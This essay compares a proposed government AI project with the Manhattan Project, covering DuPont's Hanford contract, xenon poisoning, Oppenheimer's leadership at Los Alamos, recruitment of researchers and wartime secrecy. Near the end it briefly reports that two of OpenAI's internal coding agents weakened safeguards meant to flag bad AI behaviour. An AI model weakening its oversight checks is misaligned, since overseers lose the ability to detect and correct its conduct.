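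A merged AI project also could not get the full benefit of both pooling chips and trying several approaches. The gain in computing power comes from using all the chips in one training run. If they are divided among four approaches, each team has about as much computing power as a leading company has now. Groves faced shortages of copper and labor, but he could mostly build another plant without stopping the first. An AI project that pooled existing chips would have to take them from one approach to give them to another.

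Whether to merge AI projects depends on how much of the remaining problem is a matter of scale. If current training methods can lead to AGI with only more computing power, a merger would save time and the loss of variety would matter little. If another idea is necessary, the merged project would pursue an inadequate method faster, and fewer people outside it would be free to try anything else. Advocates of merging usually assume that scale is enough. The Manhattan Project is weak support for their argument, because its leaders built so many plants when they could not make that assumption.

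Independent bets are worse for AI than they were for the bomb in one respect. In 1942 a failed method wasted money, and the project needed only one method to work. If advanced AI can cause a catastrophe, a single failure may be enough to cause one. If four companies each had a 5 percent chance of a serious accident, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one accident would be about 19 percent. A single project would not automatically be safer, since its model would be larger and no outside competitor would expose its mistakes. Still, the combined risk of several projects is a stronger reason to merge them than speed is.

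A government that wanted to copy Groves's actual arrangement would own several projects using different methods and require the teams to share what they learned. It would have to give up much of the extra computing power to keep those teams going. It would also need someone like Conant to argue against the committee when it wanted to put everything into the leading method.

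## What did private companies do, and on what terms?

The government could pursue several methods at once because it paid for every plant and owned it. It had too few people to design and run the plants, so it hired companies, most of which were new to the work. The Nuclear Museum's *Big Science* (2014) names eleven firms that Groves recruited by appealing to their executives' patriotism, and says there were dozens more. The main jobs at the production plants went to these:

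| Plant | Design and construction | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford (plutonium) | DuPont | DuPont |
| X-10, Oak Ridge (experimental reactor) | DuPont | University of Chicago, then Monsanto from July 1945 |
| K-25, Oak Ridge (gaseous diffusion) | Kellex designed it, J. A. Jones built it | Union Carbide |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge (electromagnetic separation) | Stone and Webster | Tennessee Eastman |
| S-50, Oak Ridge (thermal diffusion) | H. K. Ferguson | Fercleve, a Ferguson subsidiary |

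M. W. Kellogg, an engineering firm that designed oil refineries, created Kellex for this one job. Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary, had experience in chemical manufacturing but had never run anything like a calutron. Other companies supplied equipment. Chrysler, for example, made the vessels that held K-25's barrier, using nickel-plated steel instead of solid nickel because the metal was scarce.

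### Contracts without a price

Nobody could quote a price for a factory whose design did not exist, so the government usually signed cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, under which it repaid a company's costs and added a fee agreed in advance. Suppose the two sides expected a job to cost $100 million and set the fee at $3 million. The fee would stay at $3 million even if the cost rose to $150 million. A fee of 3 percent of costs would rise to $4.5 million, so the company would profit from its own overruns.

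A fixed fee removes that temptation but gives the company no reason to save money. The Army accepted this because it cared more about speed than cost. Tennessee Eastman ran Y-12 for $22,500 a month plus a further sum for each racetrack, a small fee for a plant that cost $478 million.

The government owned the plants, and contractors operated them. Before the war, the armed forces had mostly either run their own factories, such as the Navy's powder works at Indian Head, Maryland, or bought from companies that owned theirs. Some earlier arrangements had mixed the two, including government-financed plants for armor and guns, but the bomb project did so on a far larger scale. The contractors risked none of their own capital. The government kept everything the plants made and could change the operator. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over the same reactors.

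The government also wanted the rights to contractors' inventions. *General Patents*, a volume of the Manhattan District's own history, describes a presidential directive to control the project through patents. New contracts assigned the rights to the government, and the district's lawyers began renegotiating older contracts whose terms were weaker. They also oversaw requests for secrecy orders on patent applications, so that a contractor's filing would not make public what it had learned.

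### DuPont did not want the job

Colonel Marshall first chose Stone and Webster, a Massachusetts engineering firm, to build the plutonium plant. The Chicago physicists objected in September 1942 that the firm lacked the experience. Groves agreed and decided that only DuPont could design, build and run the plant. Arthur Compton, the Chicago laboratory's director, was relieved but warned Groves to expect strong opposition, according to the memoir extracts in Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025).

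DuPont, unusually, did all three things itself, without subcontractors. In early October it agreed to design and build a chemical separation plant, and at the end of the month Groves asked it to take on the reactors too. Its president, Walter Carpenter, later called the request "about equivalent to perpetual motion", according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves admitted that nylon, which was simple by comparison, had taken the company years to mass-produce. The directors also wanted to avoid being called war profiteers again, as critics had called them for selling gunpowder in the First World War.

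Before committing itself, the company assessed the reactor plan and told Groves that nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work. It thought mass production of plutonium might be possible by 1945 at best, and rated the chances of that as low. The forecast was sound, since the best case is roughly what happened.

The appraisal was independent in that DuPont had no stake in the physicists' design. But Gosling explains that Groves asked for it, and put three DuPont employees on the Lewis committee, to draw the company further into the project. One of the three, the chemical engineer Crawford Greenewalt, was watching when Fermi's pile first ran on 2 December. Groves had told DuPont to start design and construction the day before, without waiting for the experiment that would answer the company's main doubt.

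The museum's account says it took a call from Roosevelt to win Carpenter over, while Gosling gives the persuading to Groves. Either way, DuPont's executive committee accepted the whole job on 16 December, on terms that protected the company from almost everything except hard work:

- **Fee.** Carpenter wanted no profit at all. For legal reasons the contract needed a fee, so the parties set it at one dollar.
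- **Costs and losses.** The government repaid all of them, including a share of the company's general overheads.
- **Hazards.** The government took responsibility for the unusual dangers of the work. Vannevar Bush set this out in a letter to Roosevelt, who initialed it, and DuPont got a photographic copy.
- **Product and patents.** Both belonged to the government.
- **Staff.** DuPont's people kept their company pay and seniority. Corporate salaries were then 150 to 250 percent of what the government or a university paid for the same work.
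- **Exit.** DuPont could leave nine months after the war ended.

The indemnity mattered because radiation can injure people years after a contract ends. In Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, Groves recalls the workers who painted watch dials with radium during the First World War, many of whom later fell ill. No company could have estimated a similar liability for plutonium.

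DuPont's one-dollar fee has become a symbol of wartime patriotism. The reputation is partly deserved, because the company tied up many of its best managers and gave up a profit that other contractors took, though it did not lose money on Hanford. DuPont also vowed to stay out of the bomb business after the war, but broke that vow. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the government had only just paid the dollar when DuPont signed up to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb, again for a dollar. The article attributed the late payment to the time it took to close the first contract.

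### Who would design the reactors?

The Chemical Engineer's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2* says, with some sarcasm, that the Chicago physicists thought they could do all the development and design and leave the construction to engineers. The physicists had plans for several reactors before DuPont arrived. *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston, 2011) uses Greenewalt's diary to reconstruct what DuPont's engineers thought of them.

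The pilot reactor was to run for about a month and then stand idle for a week or two while the worst of its radioactivity decayed. Operators would then take it apart to get at the uranium. The reactor would still be far too dangerous to approach, having produced as much radioactivity as 100 kilograms of radium, much more than the world's supply. So a remotely controlled saw would cut away the copper jacket, and a crane with suction cups would lift the graphite blocks, one at a time, onto a moving belt. The operators would watch through a periscope and a long hole full of water. Chicago planned to rotate the staff so that nobody absorbed too much radiation.

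DuPont's managers found this alarming. They preferred continuous plants like their nylon works, where raw material went in at one end and product came out at the other. The physicists' plan for the full-scale reactor avoided the monthly demolition but still required cranes to pull the fuel rods out from above. At the end of December, Greenewalt complained in his diary that nobody had devised a way to unload the reactor or written an operating manual.

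He and his engineers treated the design as a series of decisions to "freeze". Once they had fixed the power level or the shielding, other teams could build on that choice even if someone later thought of a better one. Physicists used to revising an experiment as they went found this frustrating, and some thought the decisions were frozen too early.

DuPont was also more worried about accidents than Compton was. He wanted the pilot reactor in the Argonne Forest, twenty miles west of downtown Chicago, and considered the site safe. The company asked John Wheeler, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory, how bad an accident could be. He calculated that if the uranium vaporized, lethal radiation could reach five miles. About 8,750 people lived within that distance, so DuPont moved the reactor to Oak Ridge. Greenewalt admitted that the company had handled the matter badly by not consulting Compton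 first.

The physicists won the most important technical argument. In February 1943 Greenewalt gave up helium cooling and adopted the water-cooled design of Eugene Wigner, the Hungarian physicist who led Chicago's theory group. Wigner was still furious and offered to resign. He thought that DuPont had wasted about four months and ignored his advice, and that it wanted to monopolize the new industry. Compton told him that his hostility was based on false beliefs.

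Groves let the two sides argue their cases before a committee in August 1943. Officially, the committee was considering whether to build reactors that slowed neutrons with heavy water instead of graphite. The members praised DuPont but recommended a series of heavy-water reactors as a backup, with a different contractor. Groves approved only a small experimental one and left DuPont in charge of Hanford despite the complaints.

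Wigner and Fermi also believed that DuPont was too fussy about precision and was slowing the work. Groves sent the physicist Richard Tolman to check. Tolman found that the company had already relaxed its standards in several places to save time, and he advised it to look for more places to do so.

### The spare tubes

The first Hanford reactor started up on 26 September 1944. Its operators raised the power to nine megawatts, of a planned 250, and within hours the chain reaction faded and stopped. After a pause the reactor ran again, then faded again. The staff suspected a leak of water or helium, or moisture in the graphite, but ruled these out over the next few days. The timing instead fitted the decay of a radioactive substance that the reactor was producing.

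The substance was xenon-135. When uranium-235 splits, one of the common fragments turns into xenon-135 within hours. A xenon-135 nucleus is several thousand times as likely as a uranium-235 nucleus to absorb a slow neutron, and a neutron it absorbs cannot cause another fission. As the xenon built up, each fission caused, on average, less than one further fission, and the chain reaction stopped. Half of the remaining xenon then decayed about every nine hours, until the reactor could start again.

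Chicago's reactors had not shown the problem clearly because its severity depends on power. Fermi's first pile ran at half a watt and made hardly any xenon. At X-10, temperature changes had masked the effect. After Hanford staff proposed self-poisoning as the cause, the physicist Walter Zinn confirmed it within days by running a reactor at Argonne at high power.

At a steady power, the amount of xenon-135 levels off, because it decays and also turns into a harmless isotope when it absorbs neutrons. This limits the poisoning, so a reactor with enough extra uranium can make up for the neutrons the xenon absorbs and keep running.

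Hanford had room for that uranium because of DuPont. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, an engineer who had worked on the project, recalls that the calculations called for about 1,500 tubes of fuel. Hood Worthington, who led the company's design work, added a third as a margin, which was normal practice in chemical engineering:

1,500 × 4/3 = 2,000

The finished reactor had 2,004 tubes. The Chicago group had objected that such caution only caused delay. When the trouble started, about 400 of the tubes still lacked their water fittings. The reactor had reached 124 megawatts without those 400 tubes by the end of November. Workers fitted out the remaining tubes in December, and on 4 February 1945 the reactor reached its full 250 megawatts with 2,002 tubes loaded.

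Bankoff goes too far in thinking that without a large enough margin the reactor might have been useless and the United States would probably have had to invade Japan. A reactor that could reach half power with some 1,600 tubes would probably have produced some plutonium with 1,500, and the uranium bomb did not depend on Hanford. But a large loss of output would have meant a long delay, because there was barely enough plutonium for the July test and the Nagasaki bomb as it was.

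Nobody at DuPont had predicted xenon poisoning. The physicists' calculation was very good for what it covered, since by Bankoff's account the reactor first went critical at nearly the number of tubes they had expected. But the engineers knew from building other plants that a new process nearly always goes wrong in some way nobody has calculated, and that spare capacity is cheap to include at the start and very hard to add behind thick shielding later.

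The physicists understood practical matters too. Three academics from Chicago worked out that the aluminum tubes needed ribs of a different alloy, because pure aluminum ribs would have stuck to the fuel. They also persuaded the Aluminum Company of America to stop making wing spars for bombers and draw 50-foot tubes instead. Johnston sees the forced partnership between physicists and engineers as the origin of nuclear engineering, a field that neither group could have created alone.

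### The companies now own what the government owned

A government that started an AI project today would be asking the AI companies for expertise. These companies own the trained models, employ most of the leading researchers and have more than a billion users. In 1942, by contrast, the reactor physicists already worked on government contracts, and Groves brought their knowledge to a company that had to learn nuclear physics from the beginning.

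The historian Adam Tooze argued in the Financial Times that what separates AI from the Manhattan Project "is political economy" (quoted in Tooze, 2026, *Against historic normalization*), by which he means who owns the technology, who pays for it and who expects to profit. He thinks this is the real reason the comparison fails.

The Financial Times article describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy, run by experts and paid for by the public. AI developed in the private sector from the technical and commercial logic of search engines and advertising, after research budgets had shifted from government to business at the end of the Cold War. Technology companies first funded AI with their own cash. As the race became more expensive, they turned to Wall Street, so a technology its makers call dangerous now depends on what Tooze calls "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and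 jerry-rigged financial engineering".

As a result, it is hard to know how far to trust the people who understand AI best. Tooze notes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and called for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of wanting regulations that would protect their market position. DuPont's pessimistic appraisal of the reactor in 1942 was easier to believe, because the company was not selling anything and would have been glad if the government had changed its mind.

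The contrast slightly oversimplifies the history. Tooze himself cites the Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996. He points out that much of the money went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington worried enough to continue paying them. Government ownership of the plants did not prevent this. Even during the war, most contractors took a fee, and DuPont refused one in large part because it feared bad publicity.

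Still, he is right about the main difference. A wartime contractor could lose a fee if the government changed course, while an AI company's whole value depends on selling the technology the government would want to control.

### Shares, nationalization or contracts

On 5 June 2026 President Trump suggested that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, notes that Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had made a similar case for partial public ownership days earlier. Many of Trump's supporters were already angry about lost jobs, copyright and the power of a few technology executives.

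Shares would address some of those complaints by giving the public part of the profits, but they would do much less to give the government the kind of control it had in the Manhattan Project. An ordinary investor with 10 percent of a company gets 10 percent of any dividend and 10 percent of the votes, but not the model weights or the right to choose the next experiment. The government could bargain for special voting rights. During the Manhattan Project, it owned all of Hanford but no part of DuPont, and owning the site gave it far more control over plutonium than a block of DuPont shares would have.

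Government shareholding would also create a conflict of interest. If the government had owned part of Anthropic a week later, when the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models, officials might have hesitated to damage a public investment.

Nationalization would give the state the models, the secrets and the data centers, so on paper it comes closest to the ownership of 1942. The government would have to compensate investors and either run a huge consumer business or sell it. Keeping the staff would be harder. DuPont insisted on keeping its own pay scales at Hanford because it did not think it could ask its best people to give up salary and rank to become civil servants, even in a world war. AI researchers could refuse those terms too, and if they left, the government could still use the lab's model but might struggle to improve it.

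The best reply to Tooze is that private ownership was as normal in 1942 as it is now, and the Army hired DuPont, Union Carbide and Kodak rather than taking them over. It paid their costs and let them use their own managers and methods. A government that signed contracts with the AI labs, as Michael Kuiken of the US-China commission proposed, would therefore follow the wartime example more closely than one that seized them.

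An AI project that closely copied the Manhattan Project would look something like Hanford. The government would pay for and own a secure data center, and would also own any model trained or new method discovered there. A lab would design the system and run it with its own staff, while continuing its commercial business elsewhere. The government would cover the lab's costs and pay it a fixed fee. If the lab performed badly or wanted to leave, another could take over the same machines and model weights, as General Electric took over the reactors at Hanford.

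The labs would probably resist those terms, because their position is different from DuPont's. Plutonium did not compete with nylon, so DuPont could hand over everything it learned at Hanford without harming its main business. A model that a lab trained for the government would be very close to the one it sells, and the methods behind it would be the lab's most valuable property. The company would want to use its secrets on the project without giving them up, and to keep any new ones it developed there. A contract could separate the old secrets from the new, but the same researchers would be working with both.

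The labs might be much keener on the protection DuPont got against damage claims. In 1942 the government accepted the hazards of plutonium, but it also got the plutonium and decided how to use it. If it now offered AI companies a similar indemnity and the long contracts that the US-China commission requested, but let them keep the models, the public would bear the risk of a technology it did not control. The contracts would resemble Groves's but give the companies more than DuPont asked for.

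## What did Oppenheimer's leadership add at Los Alamos?

Groves picked J. Robert Oppenheimer to lead Los Alamos, though he was a theoretical physicist who had never run anything bigger than a university research group. At Hanford, by contrast, Groves relied on a company with long experience of building factories. In Harvard Gazette's *closer look at father of atomic bomb* (2023), the historian Steven Shapin calls Oppenheimer "a very unlikely choice" and repeats a colleague's remark that he couldn't run a hamburger stand.

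### Why Groves chose him

According to Gosling, people worried at the time that Oppenheimer had little administrative experience, left-wing sympathies, and no Nobel Prize, although several of the scientists he would direct had won one. His politics were a real security problem because his wife and his brother had both belonged to the Communist Party.

Groves had few alternatives to Oppenheimer. Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the obvious candidates, were already running other parts of the project. In his memoir, Groves recalls asking the Military Policy Committee to name someone better, and after a few weeks nobody had. In July 1943, with the laboratory already at work, he ordered the Army's security officers to clear Oppenheimer without delay, regardless of the information they had about him.

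The laboratory was also partly Oppenheimer's idea. In 1942 several universities were working separately on the physics of the bomb, and he was among the scientists who wanted to bring the work together. Groves agreed to his suggestion of an isolated site, and in November they inspected two places in northern New Mexico that Oppenheimer knew from his ranch nearby. They chose a mesa occupied by a boys' school whose owners were eager to sell.

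### Scientists refuse to be officers

Groves first planned a military laboratory in which the scientists would hold Army commissions. Oppenheimer accepted this, but some of the people he most wanted to recruit did not. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's radar laboratory, thought a military environment was wrong for research. Many scientists feared that a chain of command would lead to bad scientific decisions, since the person who understands an experiment may not hold the highest rank.

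At Oppenheimer's request, Conant and Groves wrote a letter that he could show to recruits. They said that the work had the president's authority and was of the utmost national importance, and they promised that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. They expected security to require military control after that, but the laboratory never came under it. Oppenheimer would direct the science, while the Army would maintain and guard the site. Bacher joined on the understanding that he would resign as soon as the laboratory became military. Rabi never moved to Los Alamos but became a valuable adviser.

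Oppenheimer contributed in this episode by listening. He had been willing to wear a uniform, but he changed the plan when he found that he would lose the staff over it.

The University of California, where Oppenheimer taught, became the scientists' civilian employer. By the end of 1942 it had contracted to provide the laboratory's supplies and personnel. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000), a sociological study of his authority, shows that the university played only a small part. It handled business management and procurement. Oppenheimer and the Army officer who commanded the post both reported to Groves, who closely monitored the technical work by telephone, teletype and frequent visits.

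By May 1945 the laboratory employed just over 2,200 people, and about half were enlisted men with technical training, whom the Army had organized into a Special Engineer Detachment. They worked under civilian group leaders, though Groves at one point wanted to put junior officers in charge of them at the explosives sites. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who ran the explosives work, objected that the Army was unlikely to find young officers who knew more than some of the enlisted men, and that dividing authority would slow the work. He seems to have won the argument. The detachment's commander even abolished reveille and calisthenics.

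### Boards and a weekly meeting

Oppenheimer first guessed that the job might take as few as six scientists, or several hundred people with support staff. The population of Los Alamos, including families, reached about 3,500 by the end of 1943 and 8,750 in June 1945. The organization had begun as a group of colleagues, but as it grew it needed committees.

Oppenheimer set up a Governing Board at the top of the laboratory to advise him, but it began making policy itself. Its members were division leaders, senior administrators and people who kept in touch with the other sites. They decided how much priority each bomb design should get, and also dealt with pay scales and relations with the Army post. By June 1944 the nontechnical business was taking up too much time, so Oppenheimer replaced the board with two others, one technical and one administrative. A Coordinating Council below the board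 included the leaders of the small research groups, who knew more about the daily work.

Every scientifically qualified member of staff could attend a weekly Colloquium. Speakers from across the laboratory reported their progress, and the organizers expected the audience to suggest solutions to problems outside their own fields. The meetings were good for morale and sometimes brought a problem to someone who could solve it, but they went against the security rules that Groves enforced elsewhere.

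Oppenheimer gave the scientists at Los Alamos a good deal of personal attention. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, remembered that people felt Oppenheimer cared what each of them was doing. Edward Teller, a brilliant but difficult theorist, wanted to work on a hydrogen bomb, which could not be ready during the war. Oppenheimer let him, and brought Rudolf Peierls into Bethe's group to replace him. This kept Teller at Los Alamos without letting him delay the fission bombs.

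### The plutonium gun fails

From the beginning, the laboratory put most of its effort into the gun design, especially the plutonium version. Plutonium was the harder case, so a gun that worked for it would need only minor changes for uranium. A small group studied implosion as a backup. In March 1944 two plutonium guns arrived and passed their field tests.

The main danger was that stray neutrons could make the bomb fizzle before the two pieces of plutonium had fully come together. The designers wanted to join the pieces at about 3,000 feet per second to keep that interval as short as possible. They already knew that light-element impurities in the plutonium would give off neutrons, but chemists could remove these impurities and were making good progress by the summer.

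Chemists could do nothing about spontaneous fission, in which plutonium nuclei split by themselves. Its rate seemed manageable in the first samples, which came from the Berkeley cyclotron. In April 1944 Los Alamos received the first plutonium made in a reactor, the X-10 pile at Oak Ridge. The rate in this plutonium was five times as high, according to Lenfle. The extra fissions came from plutonium-240, which Glenn Seaborg had warned a reactor was likely to produce.

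A simple calculation shows why a factor of five matters. Suppose that with cyclotron plutonium the gun had a 90 percent chance of closing before a stray neutron appeared. If neutrons arrive at random, five times as many of them would reduce the chance to:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent

At twenty times the original rate, it would be 12 percent. The 90 percent figure is only an illustration, but the direction was clear, and plutonium from Hanford's much more powerful reactors was likely to be worse than the X-10 samples.

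The gun couldn't be made fast enough to get around this. Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another isotope separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, to separate two isotopes that differ by one neutron instead of three. The physicists kept measuring until July, hoping for a better result, but did not get one. When Oppenheimer and Groves gave up the plutonium gun that month, Hanford was close to producing a material that no working bomb design could use.

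### Two weeks in the summer of 1944

Oppenheimer then reorganized the laboratory around implosion in about two weeks. Kistiakowsky took charge of a new Explosives Division, and another new division, G (for "gadget", meaning the bomb), worked on the physics. The uranium gun stayed with William Parsons, the Navy captain who ran the ordnance work. The gun was mostly an engineering job by then, so Parsons could spare people.

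Few of the staff knew hydrodynamics, the study of how fluids flow, which they now needed because metal under the pressure of an implosion behaves much like a liquid. The explosive charges, called lenses, had to be shaped so that the shock wave closed in evenly on the plutonium. Detonators all around the bomb had to fire together, and a device at the center had to release neutrons at the right moment. For each of these problems the scientists tried several overlapping methods, as the project had done with uranium enrichment.

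According to Thorpe and Shapin, the two implosion divisions had almost 35 percent of the staff by July 1945, although chemists, machinists and theorists in other divisions also worked on saving the plutonium bomb. Lenfle's claim that the entire laboratory concentrated on it is a little too strong.

Oppenheimer froze the bomb's design in early 1945, probably on 28 February. The physicists could always think of an improvement, and the freeze held them to the same discipline that DuPont's engineers had imposed at Hanford. He then set up the Cowpuncher Committee to supervise the implosion program closely until the bomb was ready.

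He also asked for a full test. Groves was reluctant because it would be expensive and use plutonium that the project could barely spare, but he agreed because the design was still so uncertain. If an untested bomb had failed over Japan, it would have wasted the same plutonium, and the enemy might have recovered the remains.

### How much of this was Oppenheimer?

Oppenheimer's colleagues gave him much of the credit. Enrico Fermi said he thought of "directors and directors and Oppenheimer, who is unique". Teller called him probably the best laboratory director he had ever seen, and his praise carries more weight than most because the two men were often at odds. Several colleagues used the word "charisma".

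The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" to mean authority that rests on a person's seemingly extraordinary gifts, as opposed to the authority of offices and rules. Thorpe and Shapin ask what role it played in a large technical organization. They describe Oppenheimer's charisma as an "interactional accomplishment", meaning that he and the people around him produced it together.

Los Alamos was part Army base, part university and part factory, and its residents disagreed about how it should work. Scientists who wanted an open, fairly equal community could point to Oppenheimer as the person who stood for it. When they praised his openness, they were also arguing for that kind of laboratory, and their belief in him made it easier for him to run the laboratory that way.

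Descriptions of his appearance offer some evidence for this. Friends and colleagues often wrote about his intense blue eyes. A machine operator's young son, who remembered the eyes more than anything else, thought him a very gentle man. Roger Robb, the lawyer who questioned him at his 1954 security hearing, thought his eyes were the iciest he had ever seen. The effect must have depended partly on who was looking. The hamburger stand remark suggests something similar about his reputation as a manager, which was poor before he ran a laboratory.

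Thorpe and Shapin also point out that the admiration came mostly from scientists, especially physicists. Oppenheimer was less prominent in other people's accounts. Much of the testimony also dates from after the war, when people knew the bomb had worked. If implosion had failed, the same colleagues might have remembered him as the director who spent a year backing a gun design that didn't work.

The switch to implosion is the strongest evidence for Oppenheimer's leadership, but it depended on work that had begun long before the crisis. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist in Parsons's division, had been testing implosion since 1943. Parsons gave the tests low priority and didn't get along with Neddermeyer, and the early implosions were slow and lopsided. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested a much faster implosion. He argued that it would be more symmetrical and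 would compress the plutonium so much that a bomb would need less of it, and that the plutonium could be less pure.

Oppenheimer was excited by the idea and gave Kistiakowsky the job of making it work. By March 1944 Parsons's group had a prototype of the implosion bomb ready for tests with B-29s. So in July Oppenheimer had a theory, an explosives expert and a rough weapon to build on. Without them, he would have been moving people to a problem nobody had started on, a year before the Trinity test.

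Oppenheimer deserves part of the credit for that preparation, because he and Groves had insisted on a backup and he saw at once why von Neumann's suggestion mattered. But he had given implosion little priority for most of 1943. Another competent director would probably also have abandoned the gun design, since the measurements left no alternative. It seems less likely that specialists would have given up a year's work and started on something unfamiliar so quickly under another director. Their trust in Oppenheimer must have helped, and so did the weekly meetings where they had already heard about one another's problems.

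The 2003 article *J. Robert Oppenheimer* supports a modest version of the "great leader" explanation. It argues that he had difficulty setting a compelling goal for a community unless one already existed when he took over. Los Alamos already had such a goal. An AGI project would be harder for someone with his talents, because its goal is much less settled.

### Would AI researchers come?

Oppenheimer recruited most of his senior staff in the first three months of 1943. Many of them were already doing war research at universities, which could lend their professors to the government without losing customers. They also feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

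Leading AI researchers mostly work for competing companies. California law generally lets employees leave for a rival, but they can't take trade secrets with them. A government project that hired people one at a time would get their ability but not the right to use much of what they knew. It would also need agreements with the companies, which would have little reason to sign after losing their best researchers to it. Contracting with whole teams looks easier than recruiting individuals for a new Los Alamos.

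The normal federal pay scale stops at around $200,000 a year, while a leading AI researcher can earn millions, much of it in shares. An AI project could avoid the federal limit by hiring researchers through an outside contractor that set its own terms, as the University of California did for the scientists at Los Alamos. Shares would be harder to deal with, because researchers would either keep a stake in one of the companies the project dealt with or want a large sum for giving it up.

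A citizenship requirement might exclude more people than low pay would. Many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, many of them in China, and normally only American citizens can get a security clearance. Los Alamos would have been much weaker if it had applied such a rule strictly. Emilio Segrè, whose group measured the spontaneous fission of plutonium, was an Italian who became an American citizen only in 1944, and a team of scientists came from Britain. One of the British team, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy, so officials have reason to worry about foreign staff. Still, an AI project that turned away every noncitizen would lose some of its best people, who could keep working for its competitors, perhaps in other countries.

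Political objections are the hardest to predict. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyze drone footage, and the company did not renew its contract. A real threat from a foreign AI program might change minds, as the German threat did in 1942. But some researchers think that racing is itself the danger, and an appeal to beat a rival would confirm their fears. The government forced Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market in June 2026, so its staff might also want to know how officials would treat their advice.

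Conant and Groves's letter suggests how to approach such people. They told scientists who would direct their work and what the Army would control, rather than appealing to patriotism alone. An AI project would probably need to make similar promises about who could order a training run, who could refuse one and what the government might do with the model. Bacher's threat to resign gave the 1943 promise some force. Researchers now would want promises they could still enforce after handing over their best ideas.

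### What if AI does the research?

The value of gathering people also depends on how much of the work people still do. The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results for coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own:

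| Research tasks handed to agents | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25%, August to October |

These are shares of the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so they don't mean agents do 46 percent of OpenAI's research. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate since March, which would affect the trend. Even so, success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

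Use of agents is also growing very fast. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Emberson, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describes similar growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use $600,000 worth over 250 working days. A project with a thousand such researchers would use $600 million worth a year, a minor expense in a national program.

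When a survey posed the choice as a hypothetical, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 40 percent of their team to keep the AI agents. If that is even roughly right, a state project that recruited excellent people but lacked the companies' best internal models would start well behind. It would need to get those models from the companies that own them. A project that had them might need far fewer recruits than Los Alamos did, which would ease the problems of pay and clearance.

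AI agents are weakest at the kind of work that mattered most in 1944. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the most advanced systems still perform poorly when a research problem has no fixed path, though this may not prevent AI from speeding up its own development. Monitoring a training run is a bit like measuring spontaneous fission, in that both are demanding tasks with a clear purpose. Realizing that a neglected idea could replace the laboratory's main design, and persuading other people to work on it, require different abilities.

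For now, automation makes a small group of experienced researchers more valuable and reduces the need for the hundreds who would once have carried out their plans. The group would also have to watch the AI agents, and a project with fewer people would have fewer chances to notice when an agent misbehaved. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI.

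Bacher and Rabi could change the Army's plans because Los Alamos needed them. Researchers who want conditions on a state AI project likewise have more bargaining power while the project still needs them. If AI agents improve at open-ended research, a government could eventually run an AGI project with very few willing scientists.

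## What did secrecy achieve, and could an AI project be kept secret?

Groves wanted each person to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else", a rule called compartmentalization. Los Alamos was unusual in letting its scientists discuss one another's work. The project stayed secret from the American public and most of Congress, and there is no sign that German or Japanese spies uncovered it. The Soviet Union did learn of it, through spies working inside Los Alamos.

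### Need to know

The scientists began the secrecy themselves. In 1939 refugee physicists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission. The colleagues declined at first but changed their minds because of the war in Europe. In April 1940 a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most of them to withhold sensitive papers. The government's research agencies then limited what each laboratory could learn from the others.

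*Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, describes how the Army applied the same idea to almost everything. Employees worked in small teams where possible and could not inspect or discuss what other teams did. Officers divided up blueprints so that nobody could work out the whole plant from the one they held. They told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Some workers at the electromagnetic plant got a plausible but false account of what they were making.

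Laboratories needed written agreements to exchange results. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer settled what the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could share. Information had to benefit the work at both places, and only people named in the agreement could pass it on. They could not share information about production reactors, weapons or schedules. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago and talk in person.

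The discussions Oppenheimer allowed at Los Alamos were an exception, and they stayed "inside the fence", in the words of the Nuclear Museum. Residents had to leave their outgoing letters unsealed for the censors. Richard Feynman, who worked there as a young physicist, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the censors sent back a letter in which he had written out 1 divided by 273, because the digits looked like a code.

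### The project's own counterintelligence service

Groves did not want to depend on the rest of the Army for security. John Lansdale, a lawyer and Army officer, ran a security group for him inside the Pentagon under the name of an ordinary review office. When the War Department decided to transfer domestic counterintelligence to other commands starting in January 1944, Groves moved Lansdale's unit into the Manhattan District instead. The district eventually had eleven branch intelligence offices, from New York to Pasadena.

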